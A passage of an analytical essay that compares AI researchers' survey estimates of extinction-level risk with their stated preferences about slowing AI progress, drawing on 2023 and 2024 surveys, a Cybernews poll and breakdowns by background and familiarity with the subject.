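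In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but only 34% preferred slower AI progress. So at least 17% of researchers saw a substantial danger and still didn't want AI to slow down. The true figure is probably higher, because some of those who preferred slower progress likely gave lower estimates of the risk.

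The Cybernews poll had a similar result. According to Playtech, about 64% of researchers found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Since about 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, at least about a quarter must have found the danger plausible without favouring a slowdown. They may have expected a slowdown to fail or backfire, or thought a "somewhat plausible" risk was too weak a reason to act.

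Changes over time suggest the same. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer to the general question about extinction doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share who preferred slower progress stayed at about a third. The doubling exaggerates the change because many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Still, if estimates of danger largely determined the preferred pace, the share wanting slower progress might have risen at least a little.

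Researchers could test this more directly by comparing each person's answers to two questions in the 2023 survey, since AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses. Of the 2,778 participants, 2,704 gave probabilities for how good or bad advanced AI would be in the long run, including outcomes as bad as extinction. At most 74 people skipped that question, so at least 601 of the 675 who gave a preferred pace also answered it. Grace and colleagues break down several results by respondents' background, but not the answers about pace.

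Their breakdown by profession covers only estimates of danger. Researchers in universities and in industry both gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The median was 10% for those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. If a pause affected risk in proportion to its starting level, the similar estimates from universities and industry would do little to explain disagreement about a pause's effect. Whether a pause raises or lowers risk depends on other beliefs, such as whether rivals would stop too, and people in industry may see those differently.

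Familiarity with the subject seems to matter more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them.

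Neither finding shows how familiarity with the subject affects views about pausing. The veterans Muehlhauser spoke to in 2021 knew it well and still disagreed about the speed of progress.
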